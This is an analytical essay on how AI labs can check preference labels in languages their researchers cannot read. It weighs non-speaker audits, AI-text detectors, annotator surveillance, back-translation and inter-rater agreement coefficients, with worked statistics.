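The same study is also the best-known test of whether people can judge text in languages they don't know. It covered web text, mostly sentences paired with supposed translations, and not preference labels. The auditors were 51 volunteers from language-technology research, together proficient in about 70 languages. They checked 205 samples, each generally made up of 100 random lines from one collection in one language. One person marked each line as acceptable or as a particular kind of error. If the team couldn't find a speaker, a volunteer made educated guesses with dictionaries and web searches. Each sample took from under two minutes to two hours to check.

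In the audit, 15 samples had no acceptable sentences, and 87 had fewer than half. To test how reliable non-speakers are, Kreutzer and colleagues had people without proficiency repeat the work of proficient auditors in ten languages of CCAligned, a collection of translated web pages. The two groups agreed on whether a sentence was acceptable 79% of the time on average. The researchers call this strong evidence that good annotation doesn't require proficiency.

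That conclusion looks too generous. In some languages nearly every sentence was bad, so someone could have scored well without looking at them. The last column below shows roughly what a person would have scored by giving every sentence the more common verdict.

| Language | Non-proficient auditor matched proficient one | Acceptable sentences | Score for one fixed verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 91% | 58% | 58% |
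| Chinese (Taiwan) | 81% | 46% | 54% |
| Afrikaans | 77% | 63% | 63% |
| Turkish | 64% | 45% | 55% |
| Bambara | 96% | 6% | 94% |
| Javanese | 92% | 5% | 95% |

Over all ten languages, the fixed verdict would have scored about 67%. The non-proficient auditors clearly beat that in Spanish, but their high score in Bambara was almost entirely due to the very poor quality of the data. They did worse when they had to name the type of error, with scores across the ten languages averaging about 54% for six categories, although the paper gives the mean as 66%. On OSCAR, a collection without translations, they matched the experts 98% of the time with the full set of categories, but deciding whether a line is in Bavarian is easier than judging a translation into Turkish.

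Without reading the language, the auditors could recognize strings of symbols and text in the wrong script. They also noticed when "24 March" in English appeared beside "14 Novembro" in Portuguese, and when the same mistranslated word kept appearing. Searching the web for a whole sentence often led them to the original page, where the address or headline showed which language it was.

They had no comparable method for checking style. They were instructed to forgive translation mistakes if most of the meaning came across, and the categories didn't include text that was correct but unnatural. Yet the choice between two fluent answers often depends on how natural they sound. A researcher who can't read Tamil might notice that one answer had slipped into Hindi script or repeated a paragraph, and would have reason to question an annotator who kept preferring such answers. If both necklace answers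 are in Tamil and free of such visible faults, these methods give the researcher no reason to question either choice.

### Detectors of AI-written text

Annotators' written reasons can also be run through detectors of AI-written text, such as ZeroGPT. Many of these detectors measure how predictable the words are, which makes them more likely to flag text by people writing in a second language. The review *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) describes a 2023 test of seven detectors on English exam essays by Chinese students. One detector flagged nearly 98% of the essays as machine-written, while the detectors rarely flagged texts by native speakers. The detectors could make the same mistake with an annotator who explains a Tamil choice in plain, careful English. They are also less reliable on short passages and on text written partly by a machine, and an annotator's reason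 may be both.

AI-text detectors are no safer for checking reasons written in other languages. *Luminol-AIDetect* (2026) compares detectors in 18 languages and finds that most existing ones largely fail, especially on Chinese, Arabic, Greek and Cyrillic text and on languages with many accented letters, such as Czech. This is partly because the underlying language models break such text into many small fragments, which makes their estimates of predictability unstable. The researchers were presenting a rival detector, so they had an interest in this result, but they cite an earlier study that found the same pattern. For Arabic, *AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text* (2025) notes that little research exists.

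AI-text detectors can often flag human writing by mistake, even at a strict setting. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) used an open version of the detector Pangram with a threshold that should have flagged 1% of human text. The detector flagged 4.5% of English-only control pages and 28.5% of bilingual ones. These figures are somewhat too high as error rates, since some of the control pages may have contained machine text.

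Suppose that 50 of 1,000 reasons are machine-written and the detector flags all 50. If it also flags 28.5% of the human-written reasons, that adds 271 false positives, and about 84% of its flags are wrong. If it flags 4.5% of the human-written reasons, that adds 43 false positives, and nearly half of its flags are still wrong.

A lab can set its detector to make fewer false accusations, but the detector may then catch very little machine text. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026), a study of detection in Russian, cites an audit in which open detectors mistook up to 78% of human text for machine text. When the auditors allowed only 0.5% false accusations, only one commercial detector still worked. The study also cites research on human readers. Five people who used language models daily made a single error on 300 English articles, but participants in a Japanese survey recognized only 31.5%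 of human texts as human. Skilled readers may do better than the software, but the lab would need ones who read the language being checked.

### Identity checks and the Outlier complaints

Location and identity checks address a different problem, the trade in annotator accounts. According to AlgorithmWatch, sellers get around location checks by using residential proxies, which route a connection through a household in the right country and are harder to spot than ordinary VPNs. Document checks can also fail, because the person who rents out an account can supply a real passport. Repeated face checks make renting harder, but an owner who shares the earnings may be willing to appear for each one.

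Annotators' behaviour may reveal more. The coordinator who had lost 40 accounts was sure his proxies weren't the reason, but he couldn't work out what the company was detecting. Outlier said it uses "real-time behavioral signals" but gave no details.

European regulators are now being asked to decide how much of this monitoring is lawful. On 27 October 2026, the Vienna-based privacy group noyb announced five complaints against Scale AI, Outlier's owner, under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR (*AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers*). It filed two in Austria and one each in France, Italy and the Netherlands. Rijo (2026), in *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers*, explains that the company has no main office in the EU, so no single regulator takes the lead and each worker complained in their home country.

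The five EU privacy complaints that noyb filed over Scale AI's Outlier platform object to trackers on workers' devices, repeated face and document checks by the verification firm Persona, and Scale AI's alleged failure to answer requests for personal data. One of noyb's lawyers asked, "Why should LinkedIn or Facebook know which tasks you're working on?" The French complaint alleges that one tool logged cursor movements and keyboard input, according to EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026).

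Scale AI called the allegations "unfounded and inaccurate". It said it discloses its practices and obtains workers' consent, and that the tools verify identity, prevent fraud, protect confidential projects and ensure accurate pay. No regulator had ruled on the complaints when the news reports appeared.

Preventing fraud justifies some of this monitoring better than the rest. A face check can show that a stranger has taken over a tested annotator's account, and a keystroke record can show whether text was typed or pasted. Popular AI (2026), in *The people training AI say they're being surveilled*, found that Outlier's privacy policy also allows it to share personal information with social media and advertising networks for marketing, which is much harder to justify as a way to improve Tamil labels. A lab could run most of the checks in the first table using only data from the labelling page.

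Consent is also less simple than the company's reply suggests. Outlier uses a separate screen-monitoring tool on some projects. It takes a screenshot about once a minute and can capture other tabs and private messages. Workers switch it on themselves, but those who refuse can't do paid work on the projects that require it. Popular AI points out that the company's notice for this tool names "legitimate interests" as the legal basis and expressly rules out consent.

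Under the same notice, an automated flag can lead to suspension or withheld pay, in severe cases after a single screen capture. An annotator whose capture shows a chatbot open beside the task may only have asked it to correct her English.

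## Does translating the text back reveal a bad label?

A researcher who can't read the answers can translate them into English to judge whether a particular choice was right, which timing and paste records can't show. Translation usually reveals when a label favors a wrong or incomplete answer, but rarely when it favors bad grammar or stilted phrasing, because both answers tend to come out in good English.

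### From questionnaires to preference labels

Back-translation comes from survey research. One translator translates an English questionnaire into, say, Korean, and a second translates it back without seeing the original. The researchers then compare the two English versions and look into any differences. The psychologist Richard Brislin, who popularized the method, asked 94 bilingual people at the University of Guam to translate or back-translate six essays (Brislin, 1970). They worked in ten languages, and the quality of their translations depended on the language, the subject and the difficulty of the text.

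Innovations for Poverty Action's *Survey Translation and Back Translation*, a guide for field researchers, requires a second translator who knows neither the original text nor the purpose of the questions. Someone who knew what a question was supposed to mean might restore meaning the first translator had lost.

A lab checking preference labels is in a weaker position than a survey team. If a model wrote both answers in Tamil, no English original exists. The lab is translating the text for the first time, despite the name of the method, and has nothing to compare the English with. It can only compare judgments:

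1. The team draws a random sample of labels from one language, including labels that look perfectly normal.
2. One translator, human or machine, translates the prompt and both answers without seeing the label. The same translator should do both answers, or the researcher may end up comparing two translators' styles.
3. A researcher reads the English and chooses an answer without knowing what the annotator chose.
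4. The team compares the two choices and investigates the differences.

Many of those differences will be harmless. Even with perfect translations, a lab should expect to disagree with a careful annotator about a quarter of the time, as the researchers in Stiennon et al. did in English. It will disagree about half the time with someone who clicks at random. The gap between those two rates is easy to detect over 100 labels but not over ten.

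### A wrong answer survives translation

Suppose a parent asks in Turkish when a baby can start eating honey. The first answer contains "Bir yaşından önce bal vermeyin" (don't give honey before the age of one). The second contains "Altı aydan sonra bal verebilirsiniz" (you can give honey after six months). An annotator records "second answer much better".

Honey can give infants botulism, so the researcher chooses the first answer. Both sentences are good Turkish, and any competent translator will translate the two ages correctly. The team can ask a second translator to confirm the ages, then look at the annotator's other labels. If she repeatedly rejects the better answer, she may be reading the scale backwards. If this is her only odd choice, she probably didn't know that honey is dangerous for infants.

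The translation shows omissions and refusals just as clearly. "Üzgünüm, bu konuda yardımcı olamam" becomes "Sorry, I can't help with this", and the researcher can ask why an annotator preferred it to a harmless recipe. But the researcher has to know the subject, because a wrong answer about Turkish inheritance law will be just as hard to spot in English.

### Bad grammar often doesn't

Suppose a user writing a story in Japanese wants a sentence in which the narrator scratches his back. The table shows two possible answers, along with a similar pair in French. Both pairs come from *I play of the cello* (Nakai, Hsu and colleagues, 2026).

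| Sentence | How it reads to a native speaker | Word for word | Ordinary English |
|---|---|---|---|
| 背中を掻いた。(*Senaka o kaita*) | Natural | back (object) scratched | I scratched my back. |
| 私は私の背中を掻いた。(*Watashi wa watashi no senaka o kaita*) | Wordy, copied from English | I (topic) my back (object) scratched | I scratched my back. |
| *Je joue du violoncelle.* | Natural | I play of-the cello | I play the cello. |
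| *Je joue le violoncelle.* | Wrong, copied from English | I play the cello | I play the cello. |

Japanese speakers usually leave out "I" and "my" when both are obvious. Two native speakers slightly preferred the first Japanese sentence, so "first answer slightly better" would be a good label. But both sentences translate back into the same English, so the researcher records a tie, and the check counts this as a disagreement with a careful annotator.

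An annotator who knows no Japanese and pastes both answers into a translator sees what the researcher sees, and will probably record a tie too. Suppose that 80 of 100 pairs differ in content and 20 only in how natural they sound, and that any two people agree on 75% of the first 80. The native speaker matches the researcher on 60 of the content pairs and on none of the other 20, which the researcher records as ties. The annotator using the translator also matches on 60 content pairs, but matches on all 20 of the others, for a total of 80. If the form doesn't allow ties, both will match on about 70. The native speaker doesn't score higher in either case.

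Translating back into English also hides differences in politeness. Tamil has an informal *nī* and a polite *nīṅkaḷ*, and both become "you", so the English won't show that a bank's assistant was rude to an elderly customer by using *nī*. Dept makes this point about formal and informal address in questionnaires in *Why back translation is inadequate to assess quality in translated surveys*. He co-founded a company that sells more elaborate translation checks, but the example is hard to dispute.

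### Why translation hides faults

Translators normally try to write well, so they may fix a clumsy sentence without mentioning it. In *Assessment of Questionnaire Translations*, Behr and Hanke (2019) planned an experiment in which they would explicitly tell back-translators not to improve the text. Translation models also tend to produce fluent text even when the input is broken, because they learn largely from fluent text.

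A fault copied from English disappears even in a word-for-word translation back into English. "Je joue le violoncelle" should be "Je joue du violoncelle", but it translates as "I play the cello". Nakai and colleagues tested how well language models recognize such faults, using a dataset called CALQUE, the linguists' word for a literal borrowing. For each idea, native speakers supplied four sentences: natural English, natural French (or another language), French built the English way, and English built the French way, such as "I play of the cello". The dataset has 5,583 pairs in seven languages, covering body parts, everyday activities and the senses. The researchers kept only pairs in which a native speaker preferred the natural version.

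They then calculated how probable each of 39 models found the two sentences in a pair. Longer sentences and rarer words lower the probability of any sentence, so they corrected for both:

score = (log p(sentence) − log p(its words separately)) / length

The second term uses only how common each word is. A model fails on a pair if the copied sentence gets the higher score. Choosing at random would fail 50% of the time.

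| Model | English | French | Chinese | German | Swedish | Japanese | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B, before instruction tuning | 5.1% | 18.7% | 36.5% | 37.8% | 43.0% | 45.9% | 57.4% |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 5.9% | 22.4% | 36.2% | 41.4% | 53.9% | 48.2% | 59.6% |
| GPT-oss 120B | 8.8% | 19.9% | 45.3% | 52.5% | 53.4% | 45.3% | 65.7% |

All 28 of the models that Nakai and colleagues class as English-centric scored the wordy sentence about scratching one's back above the natural one. Larger models did little better than smaller ones. In a separate test, the researchers wrote Japanese sentences patterned on German, Swedish, French, Portuguese and Chinese. Models rejected these more reliably than sentences patterned on English. If models also tend to produce the sentences they score highly, their most likely faults in Japanese are the ones that translate into flawless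 English.

That "if" matters because the study measured probabilities and did not ask the models to write or translate anything. The scores can also be a poor guide to what a model would write. Gemma 4 12B failed on 6.2% of English pairs before instruction tuning and on 52.8% after it, but the tuned model surely doesn't write phrases like "I play of the cello" half the time. By the paper's counts, native speakers also had only a weak preference in about 25% of the French pairs and in 40 to 46% of those in the other five non-English languages, which may partly explain why models did better in French.

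Researchers can also miss poor text when they have the English source, because the source doesn't show how well it was translated. *MMMLU* is a multilingual version of an English exam set, translated by professional human translators according to its published description. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), a study of how chatbots respond to false statements in five languages, used it as a source. The study team's Hindi speakers found that the Hindi in *MMMLU* was ungrammatical in places and looked like old machine translation. In a blind comparison of 50 items, they gave 45% of their votes to a new machine translation, 38% to a machine-edited version, and at most 17% to the original Hindi.

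### Which judgments survive?

The clearest figures come from safety labels, which depend mainly on content. Kumar, Jain and colleagues (*PolyGuard*, 2025) translated English prompts and answers into 16 languages to train a safety filter. They had three workers who knew the language check each of 50 items per language. The workers rated the translations 81 out of 100 on average, and labelled both the English text and the translation as harmful or safe.

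The majority label was nearly always the same for both texts, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no more than chance. Agreement among the three workers was 0.46. If half the items were harmful, the majority label changed on about 3 items in 100, while two workers reading the same text disagreed on about 27. Translation apparently changed far fewer labels than replacing one worker with another would have.

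This result somewhat overstates how well the method works. The same three people judged both texts and could repeat their first verdict, whereas a lab compares the judgment of an annotator who read the original with that of a researcher who read only the English. The texts were also originally written in English, so they probably contained little that was hard to express in English. Still, a request for bomb-making instructions is recognizable in any competent translation, so a researcher can reasonably use a translation to check a label that depends on whether an answer is harmful.

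It is less certain that translation preserves tone. In *Pushback in a Haystack*, one annotator marked phrases in English translations that praised, confirmed or contradicted the user's statement. Two native speakers of each language then corrected those marks on the original text. Both speakers of a language rarely rejected the same mark, but the German speakers did not accept some adjectives as praise, including *bildhaft* ("vivid") and *praxisnah* ("practical"). When both Hindi speakers or both Yoruba speakers disagreed with the English marks, the first annotator had usually made a mistake. Since the native speakers saw the English marks first, they may have accepted some that they wouldn't have chosen themselves, so translation may distort tone more often than these corrections suggest.

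### What survey researchers found

*Assessing the use of back translation* (Behr, 2017) compared back-translation with direct checks by native speakers, using records from the 2012 European Quality of Life Survey. Additional people repeated the official comparison of the English questions with their back-translations, but they didn't consistently flag the same problems. Native speakers then examined the translations directly. Their checks showed that back-translation had revealed some real problems, but had also raised quite a few false alarms and missed many problems.

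Behr and Hanke give an example of each outcome from that study:

| English question | Back-translation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Charities (e.g. fundraising, campaigning) | Election campaigning | Found a real error: the German word was *Wahlkampf*, which means an election campaign |
| Downhearted and depressed | Low and depressed | Missed an error: *depressiv* sounds more like an illness |
| A club, society or an association | An association, a collective or a federation | False alarm: the translation was fine |

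The *depressiv* example would worry a lab most. The back-translator chose a perfectly reasonable English word, and that word hid the problem.

Many survey researchers now prefer a team method called TRAPD, short for translation, review, adjudication, pretesting and documentation. Translators work independently, then reviewers go through the drafts with them, and an adjudicator decides when the text is ready for testing (Mohler, Dorer and colleagues, 2016). Everyone assesses the wording in the target language itself. The Cross-Cultural Survey Guidelines recommend this approach and no longer recommend back-translation.

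Two experiments favour team review over back-translation. In *Cross-cultural adaptation of the Health Education Impact Questionnaire*, Epstein, Osborne and colleagues (2015) made four French versions of the questionnaire, using back-translation, an expert committee, both or neither. Fifteen bilingual people ranked the committee versions best. A later German experiment started from draft translations with 29 known problems. The team approach removed all 29, while simple back-translation left 22.

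Health researchers still defend back-translation. Kulis, Whittaker and colleagues (2017), in *Reviewing back translation reports of questionnaires*, describe a general consensus in their field that reviewing the back-translation is an important step. But that step comes after researchers reconcile the forward translations and before they try the questionnaire on patients. Behr and Hanke mainly object to using back-translation as the only check, so the two sides disagree less than they first seem to.

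A better defence is that many translation faults make no difference to survey results. Epstein and colleagues gave their four versions to more than 4,000 patients, and all four worked well statistically. In the German experiment, the researchers also tested 15 questions in a web survey. The two translations produced significantly different answers to five, and only one of those differences clearly came from an error that back-translation had left behind.

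This is less reassuring for preference labels. A clumsy question may barely affect how people answer it, because they can still work out what it means. But an annotator comparing two answers with the same content may choose between them entirely because of one clumsy sentence. The team method also doesn't solve the lab's problem, since it needs several people who can read the language.

### Better ways to translate a pair

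A word-for-word gloss shows the differences that ordinary translation hides. Glosses used to require a linguist, but Nakai and colleagues generated theirs with GPT-5.1. But a gloss can also make the wrong answer look right. An English speaker choosing between "I play of-the cello" and "I play the cello" will probably choose the second, which is wrong in French. The researcher can use a gloss to find pairs that need a French speaker's opinion, but shouldn't use it to relabel them.

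Translator's notes are more useful. Bible translators have the same difficulty as a lab, because the person checking a translation often can't read it. Under guidelines on Door43, a website for Bible translators, the back-translator adds lost information in brackets, as in "we (inclusive)" or "you (feminine, plural)", and uses the same punctuation as the translation so that the checker can match the texts part by part. However, the back-translator is also supposed to use natural sentence structure, which would make the two cello sentences identical again. A lab therefore needs an extra instruction, such as "list any grammar mistakes, unsuitable levels of politeness and phrases that sound translated".

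For the Japanese pair, a translator might note that the second sentence repeats "I" and "my" unnecessarily. The researcher could then see why the annotator preferred the first. The translator should write the notes before seeing the label, or she may look for faults that justify it. Even then, the lab relies on her judgment of the Japanese, which nobody on the team can check.

Two translators working separately are more likely than one to reveal a fault in the text. If each independently fixes a given fault without mentioning it 80% of the time, at least one will reveal it 36% of the time, compared with 20% for a single translator. Two translation models are unlikely to be that independent. Nakai and colleagues found that English-centric models tended to do badly on the same sentences, with correlations of about 0.76 to 0.84 between them. Their correlations with models trained to focus on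 other languages were lower, at 0.36 to 0.64. A lab that wants a second translation should therefore probably use a model built for the language in question or pay a human translator.

If the annotators wrote their reasons in their own language, translating only those reasons takes the least work. A reason may be only 20 words long, while the two necklace answers are hundreds of words long. Behr (2015) describes a survey research team that had open-ended answers translated from languages it couldn't read. Translating the answers and sorting them into categories were closely connected in that study, so a translator needs to know what the researchers are looking for.

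If an annotator writes that "the second answer is polite, but nobody here talks like that," the researcher learns of a possible problem that translations of the two answers would probably hide. The complaint may be false, and a chatbot can write an equally convincing one. But if annotators must quote the phrase they object to, the lab can show that phrase, with a little context, to another speaker of the language and ask whether anything is wrong with it. This takes a minute or two, so the lab can check many more pairs this way than it could translate in full.

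## What does agreement among raters of one language show?

If several annotators label each pair of Tamil answers, a lab can compare their choices without translating anything. High agreement means the labels are repeatable, so another annotator from the same Tamil team would probably have picked the same answer. It doesn't mean the chosen answer was better, because annotators can share a mistake or copy one another.

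Researchers usually report agreement as a coefficient that corrects for chance. These coefficients are hard to interpret because they change with the mix of labels and the difficulty of the pairs, and because a lab can raise them a great deal just by discarding labels.

### Five ways to measure agreement

Suppose two annotators label ten pairs of Tamil answers. A negative number means the first answer is better, a positive number means the second is, and 2 is a stronger preference than 1.

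| Pair | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator A | −2 | −2 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | −1 |
| Annotator B | −2 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Squared difference | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

**Percentage agreement** is the share of pairs with identical labels, here 7 out of 10, or 70%.

**Cohen's kappa** compares that share with the agreement the two would reach if each kept the same mix of labels but assigned them at random:

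κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A used −2 on two pairs and B used it on one, so by chance both would use it on the same pair 0.2 × 0.1 = 2% of the time. Adding the chance agreement on the other three labels gives 0.02 + 0.09 + 0.09 + 0.06 = 0.26. Kappa is therefore (0.70 − 0.26) / (1 − 0.26) = 0.59. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

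**Weighted kappa** treats a small disagreement as less serious than a large one. The quadratic version uses squared differences:

weighted κ = 1 − (average squared difference) / (average squared difference expected by chance)

The observed average disagreement is 6/10 = 0.6. Comparing each of A's labels with each of B's gives an expected average of 4.4, so weighted kappa is 1 − 0.6/4.4 = 0.86. The same ten pairs therefore score 0.59 if near misses count as full disagreements and 0.86 if they count as partial ones.

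**Fleiss' kappa** works for more than two annotators, who don't have to be the same people on every item. It uses the same formula as Cohen's, but observed agreement is the share of annotator pairs who match on an item, averaged over all items, and expected agreement comes from everyone's pooled labels. Expected agreement here is 0.15² + 0.30² + 0.30² + 0.25² = 0.265, which again gives a kappa of 0.59.

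**Krippendorff's alpha** is 1 − (observed disagreement) / (expected disagreement). It allows missing labels and any measure of distance between labels. With squared differences, the observed disagreement is 0.6 and the expected disagreement between two labels drawn from the pooled twenty is 4.55, so alpha is 1 − 0.6/4.55 = 0.87.

### When 70% agreement gives a kappa of zero

Nakai and colleagues had two annotators judge 50 pairs in the Japanese control set of the CALQUE study. The annotators agreed on 70% of the pairs about whether the natural sentence was better, but their kappa was 0. The first annotator preferred the natural sentence every time and the second preferred it 70% of the time, so the agreement expected by chance was also 70% (1 × 0.70). They agreed on 86% of the pairs about whether the preference was strong, with a kappa of 0.70.

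Less extreme imbalances also matter. CALQUE's Portuguese and Japanese annotators both reached 86% agreement on the main set, but their kappas were 0.45 and 0.61 respectively. *Framing War Across Languages* (2026), a study of Wikipedia articles about wars, gives percentage agreement alongside alpha because heavily skewed answers had pushed alpha down.

Preference labels avoid much of this problem if the software shuffles the two answers, because each position then holds the better answer about half the time. If the answer from the lab's strongest model always comes first, two careful annotators might each pick the first answer on 90% of pairs. Their expected agreement is then 82%, so an observed agreement of 85% gives a kappa of only 0.17. If both annotators click the first answer every time, they agree on 100% of pairs, but their kappa is undefined (0/0).

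Agreement also depends on how much the answers vary in quality. In *CARE* (Guo, Naous and colleagues, 2025), native speakers gave scores from 1 to 10 to answers to questions about their own cultures. Alpha was 0.84 for Chinese, 0.86 for Arabic and 0.92 for Japanese. The answers came from nine models, from 7-billion-parameter ones to GPT-4o, so some were probably much better than others, which makes it easier to agree. The Arabic figure also depends on a single additional annotator. *IndoPref* (2025), an Indonesian preference dataset, reports an alpha of 0.965 for relevance and 0.862 for fluency. A lab comparing answers from two good models shouldn't expect figures this high, and lower ones wouldn't show that its annotators were worse.

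### HelpSteer3-Preference

The multilingual part of NVIDIA's HelpSteer3-Preference is a useful test case because Wang and colleagues published both the labels and the annotators' instructions. It has 8,063 pairs, of which 30% are in Chinese and 2% (about 170) are in Indonesian.

The vendor for this part, Translated, had to supply fluent speakers. Three to five of them labelled each pair independently on a scale from −3 to 3 with no zero. The instructions told them to penalize answers in the wrong language. The speakers could search the web to check facts but weren't allowed to use language models.

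| Part | Vendor | Pairs | Weighted kappa | Standard deviation of the combined labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | Scale AI | 18,638 | 0.896 | 2.04 |
| Science | Scale AI | 4,918 | 0.894 | 2.06 |
| Code | Scale AI | 8,857 | 0.897 | 1.92 |
| Multilingual | Translated | 8,063 | 0.857 | 1.70 |

The multilingual part has the lowest kappa, but its annotators may not have disagreed more than those in the other parts. Its combined labels are closer to a tie than Scale AI's, for reasons that remain unexplained. When labels are close together, annotators would differ less by chance, so the same amount of disagreement gives a lower weighted kappa. Based on the table's kappas and standard deviations, the average squared difference between two annotators was roughly 0.87 in the general part and 0.83 in the multilingual part. These figures are only estimates because the standard deviations describe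 combined labels, not individual ones.

The published 0.857 also covers all 13 languages together. Indonesian has only 170 pairs, so its labels could be much worse than the rest without noticeably changing that figure.

### What the filter does to random labels

Wang and colleagues calculated these figures after filtering the labels:

1. They removed any pair for which at least one annotator had said that neither answer was valid.
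2. If more than three annotators had labelled a pair, they kept the three labels closest to one another.
3. They dropped the pair if those three labels were more than 2 points apart.
4. They averaged the three labels and rounded the result to get the combined label.

For example, if four annotators choose −3, −1, 2 and 3, the closest three are −1, 2 and 3. These span 4 points, so the filter drops the pair. The researchers reasoned that such a pair was either too subjective or contained something important that annotators had missed. But the coefficient then measures agreement only among labels that the filter kept because they agreed.

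To see how much difference this makes, suppose three people label every pair by rolling a die marked −3, −2, −1, 1, 2 and 3. There are 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 equally likely results. A result is kept if all three labels favor the same answer, or if the labels are a mix of −1 and 1.

| Surviving results | Number | Average squared difference between two labels |
|---|---|---|
| All three favor the first answer | 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 | 4/3 |
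| All three favor the second answer | 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 | 4/3 |
| A mixture of −1 and 1 | 2 × 2 × 2 − 2 = 6 | 8/3 |
| Total | 60 | 88/60 = 1.47 |

The filter keeps 60 of the 216 results, or 28%. Among the survivors, −1 and 1 each make up 20% of the labels and the other four values 15% each. The average label is 0 and the average squared label is 0.3 × 9 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.4 × 1 = 4.3, so two unrelated labels would have an average squared difference of 2 × 4.3 = 8.6. Therefore:

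weighted κ = 1 − 1.47/8.6 = 0.83

Before filtering, kappa was 0. (Some software counts the step from −1 to 1 as one place instead of two, which gives 0.76.) Removing the six mixed results, whose combined label is 0, raises kappa to 6/7, or 0.857. This matches the published multilingual figure by coincidence, since Wang and colleagues included pairs with a combined label of 0 in their calculation.

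This doesn't mean that HelpSteer3's labels are noise. If three raters chose their labels by rolling dice, the filter would remove 72% of their pairs. A similar filter removed only 10% of the English pairs that Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) collected from Scale AI for *HelpSteer2-Preference*. Those labels had a weighted kappa of 0.489 before filtering, far above chance, and 0.843 afterwards. Dropping the pairs with a combined label of 0 (22% of the samples) raised it to 0.878. The multilingual labels may well have followed a similar pattern, but a kappa of 0.857 alone can't rule out noise, and the description of HelpSteer3 gives neither their kappa before filtering nor the share of pairs that survived.

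The share of pairs that survive the filter can also mislead if some pairs have more than three annotators. If four annotators choose at random, nearly two-thirds of the pairs survive. With five, every pair survives, because at least three must favor the same answer. The filter hides the disagreement by discarding two labels from each pair. A lab should therefore ask the vendor how many labels it discarded, as well as how many pairs.

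*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) gives more of this information for an earlier set of English ratings. Weighted kappa for helpfulness began at 0.465, reached 0.706 during the project and ended at 0.791. By then the vendor and the researchers had excluded about half of the annotations. They had also clarified the instructions, so some of the rise may reflect better work, but the published figures don't show how much.

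### Checking the same raters in English

A lab can also test its annotators in a language the team reads. In TyDIP, Srinivasan and Choi asked people to score the politeness of requests by Wikipedia editors, in batches of 5 English requests and 15 in their own language. Three people scored each request. The English requests came from a 2013 study, so the researchers could compare the new scores with the original ones. For raters of the nine languages, the correlations with the original combined scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.52.

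The researchers shuffled the scores within each batch and measured agreement again to see what careless scoring would look like. Correlations between the real scores averaged 0.36 for the English requests and 0.46 for those in the raters' own languages, compared with close to zero for the shuffled scores.

| Raters' language | Correlation on English requests | Correlation on requests in their own language |
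|---|---|---|
| Korean | 0.34 | 0.60 |
| Spanish | 0.28 | 0.52 |
| Hindi | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| Afrikaans | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| Tamil | 0.38 | 0.33 |

Srinivasan and Choi say that raters agreed more in their own language in all nine cases, but their figures for Tamil show the opposite. The Tamil raters probably weren't careless, because their English scores matched the 2013 study better (0.49) than most groups' did. The Tamil requests may have been harder to judge, or some of the raters may have known Tamil less well than they claimed.

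The same design would work for preference labels. If a quarter of each annotator's pairs were in English, the researchers could compare those labels with their own choices. They would notice an annotator who clicks at random or reads the scale backwards, but not one who reads English well and can't read Tamil. They might also wrongly suspect an excellent judge of Tamil whose English is weak.

Screening also made agreement in TyDIP more likely. Fifteen people per language took a qualifying test, and between 7 and 11 remained. One criterion was whether their politeness scores were close to a language model's on requests where the model was very confident, and people who agree with the same model tend to agree with one another.

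Correlation can also overstate agreement because it ignores consistent differences in how high raters score. *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026) reports correlations of about 0.17 between three annotators who scored the output of eight systems. The researchers first described this as low but positive agreement. When they then calculated alpha, it was only 0.014 because one annotator gave much higher scores than the others. On a preference scale, that kind of difference is a bias toward one position. If one annotator's labels are always 2 points closer to "second answer much better" than another's, their correlation is perfect even though they choose different answers on close pairs.

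### Removing annotators who disagree

Agreement can also identify raters whose work differs from everyone else's. For *Multilingual Contextual Affective Analysis of LGBT People Portrayals in Wikipedia*, Park, Yan and colleagues (2020) collected judgments about verbs in English, Russian and Spanish news sentences. Annotators said, for example, whether "the firefighter rescued the boy" gives the firefighter more power than the boy. Three annotators labeled each sentence. They had to score at least 70% on a quiz before starting and maintain that score on quiz questions mixed into the work.

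Afterwards the researchers calculated how often each worker had disagreed with the other two. They discarded the judgments of anyone whose rate was more than one standard deviation from the average, which removed 14.4% of the workers. They kept only sentences that still had at least two judgments.

Average alpha was still only 0.22 for English, 0.31 for Russian and 0.26 for Spanish. Most disagreements were between "neutral" and another judgment. When the researchers counted only directly opposite judgments as disagreements, pairwise agreement was 92.5%. They concluded that the task was subjective, and that very high agreement would have suggested they had oversimplified it.

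A cutoff like theirs removes people from almost any group. If disagreement rates follow a bell curve, about 16% of people are more than one standard deviation above the average, so the rule would remove roughly the same share of a careful pod as of a careless one. It would also remove a careful person whose dialect is rare in the pod. If six annotators come from Cairo and two from Casablanca, the two Moroccans will probably have the highest disagreement rates, and dropping them will raise agreement but make the labels a worse guide to what Moroccans want. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025), which tests several filters including one based on average kappa, warns that filtering out spammers can distort the distribution of labels.

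A lab can reduce this risk by setting a fixed minimum agreement rate instead of a relative one. If careful annotators agree on 73% of pairs, someone who agrees with them on 50% is probably choosing at random, while someone at 68% may just have different taste. Before dismissing an annotator, the researchers can translate some of the pairs that person labeled or ask another speaker of the language about the labels.

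### When everyone makes the same mistake

If everyone in a group of German raters learned the language as an adult, they may all miss an error such as "der Mädchen" for "das Mädchen" and agree on the wrong answer. They will also agree in preferring formal language if the vendor tells them all that it is better.

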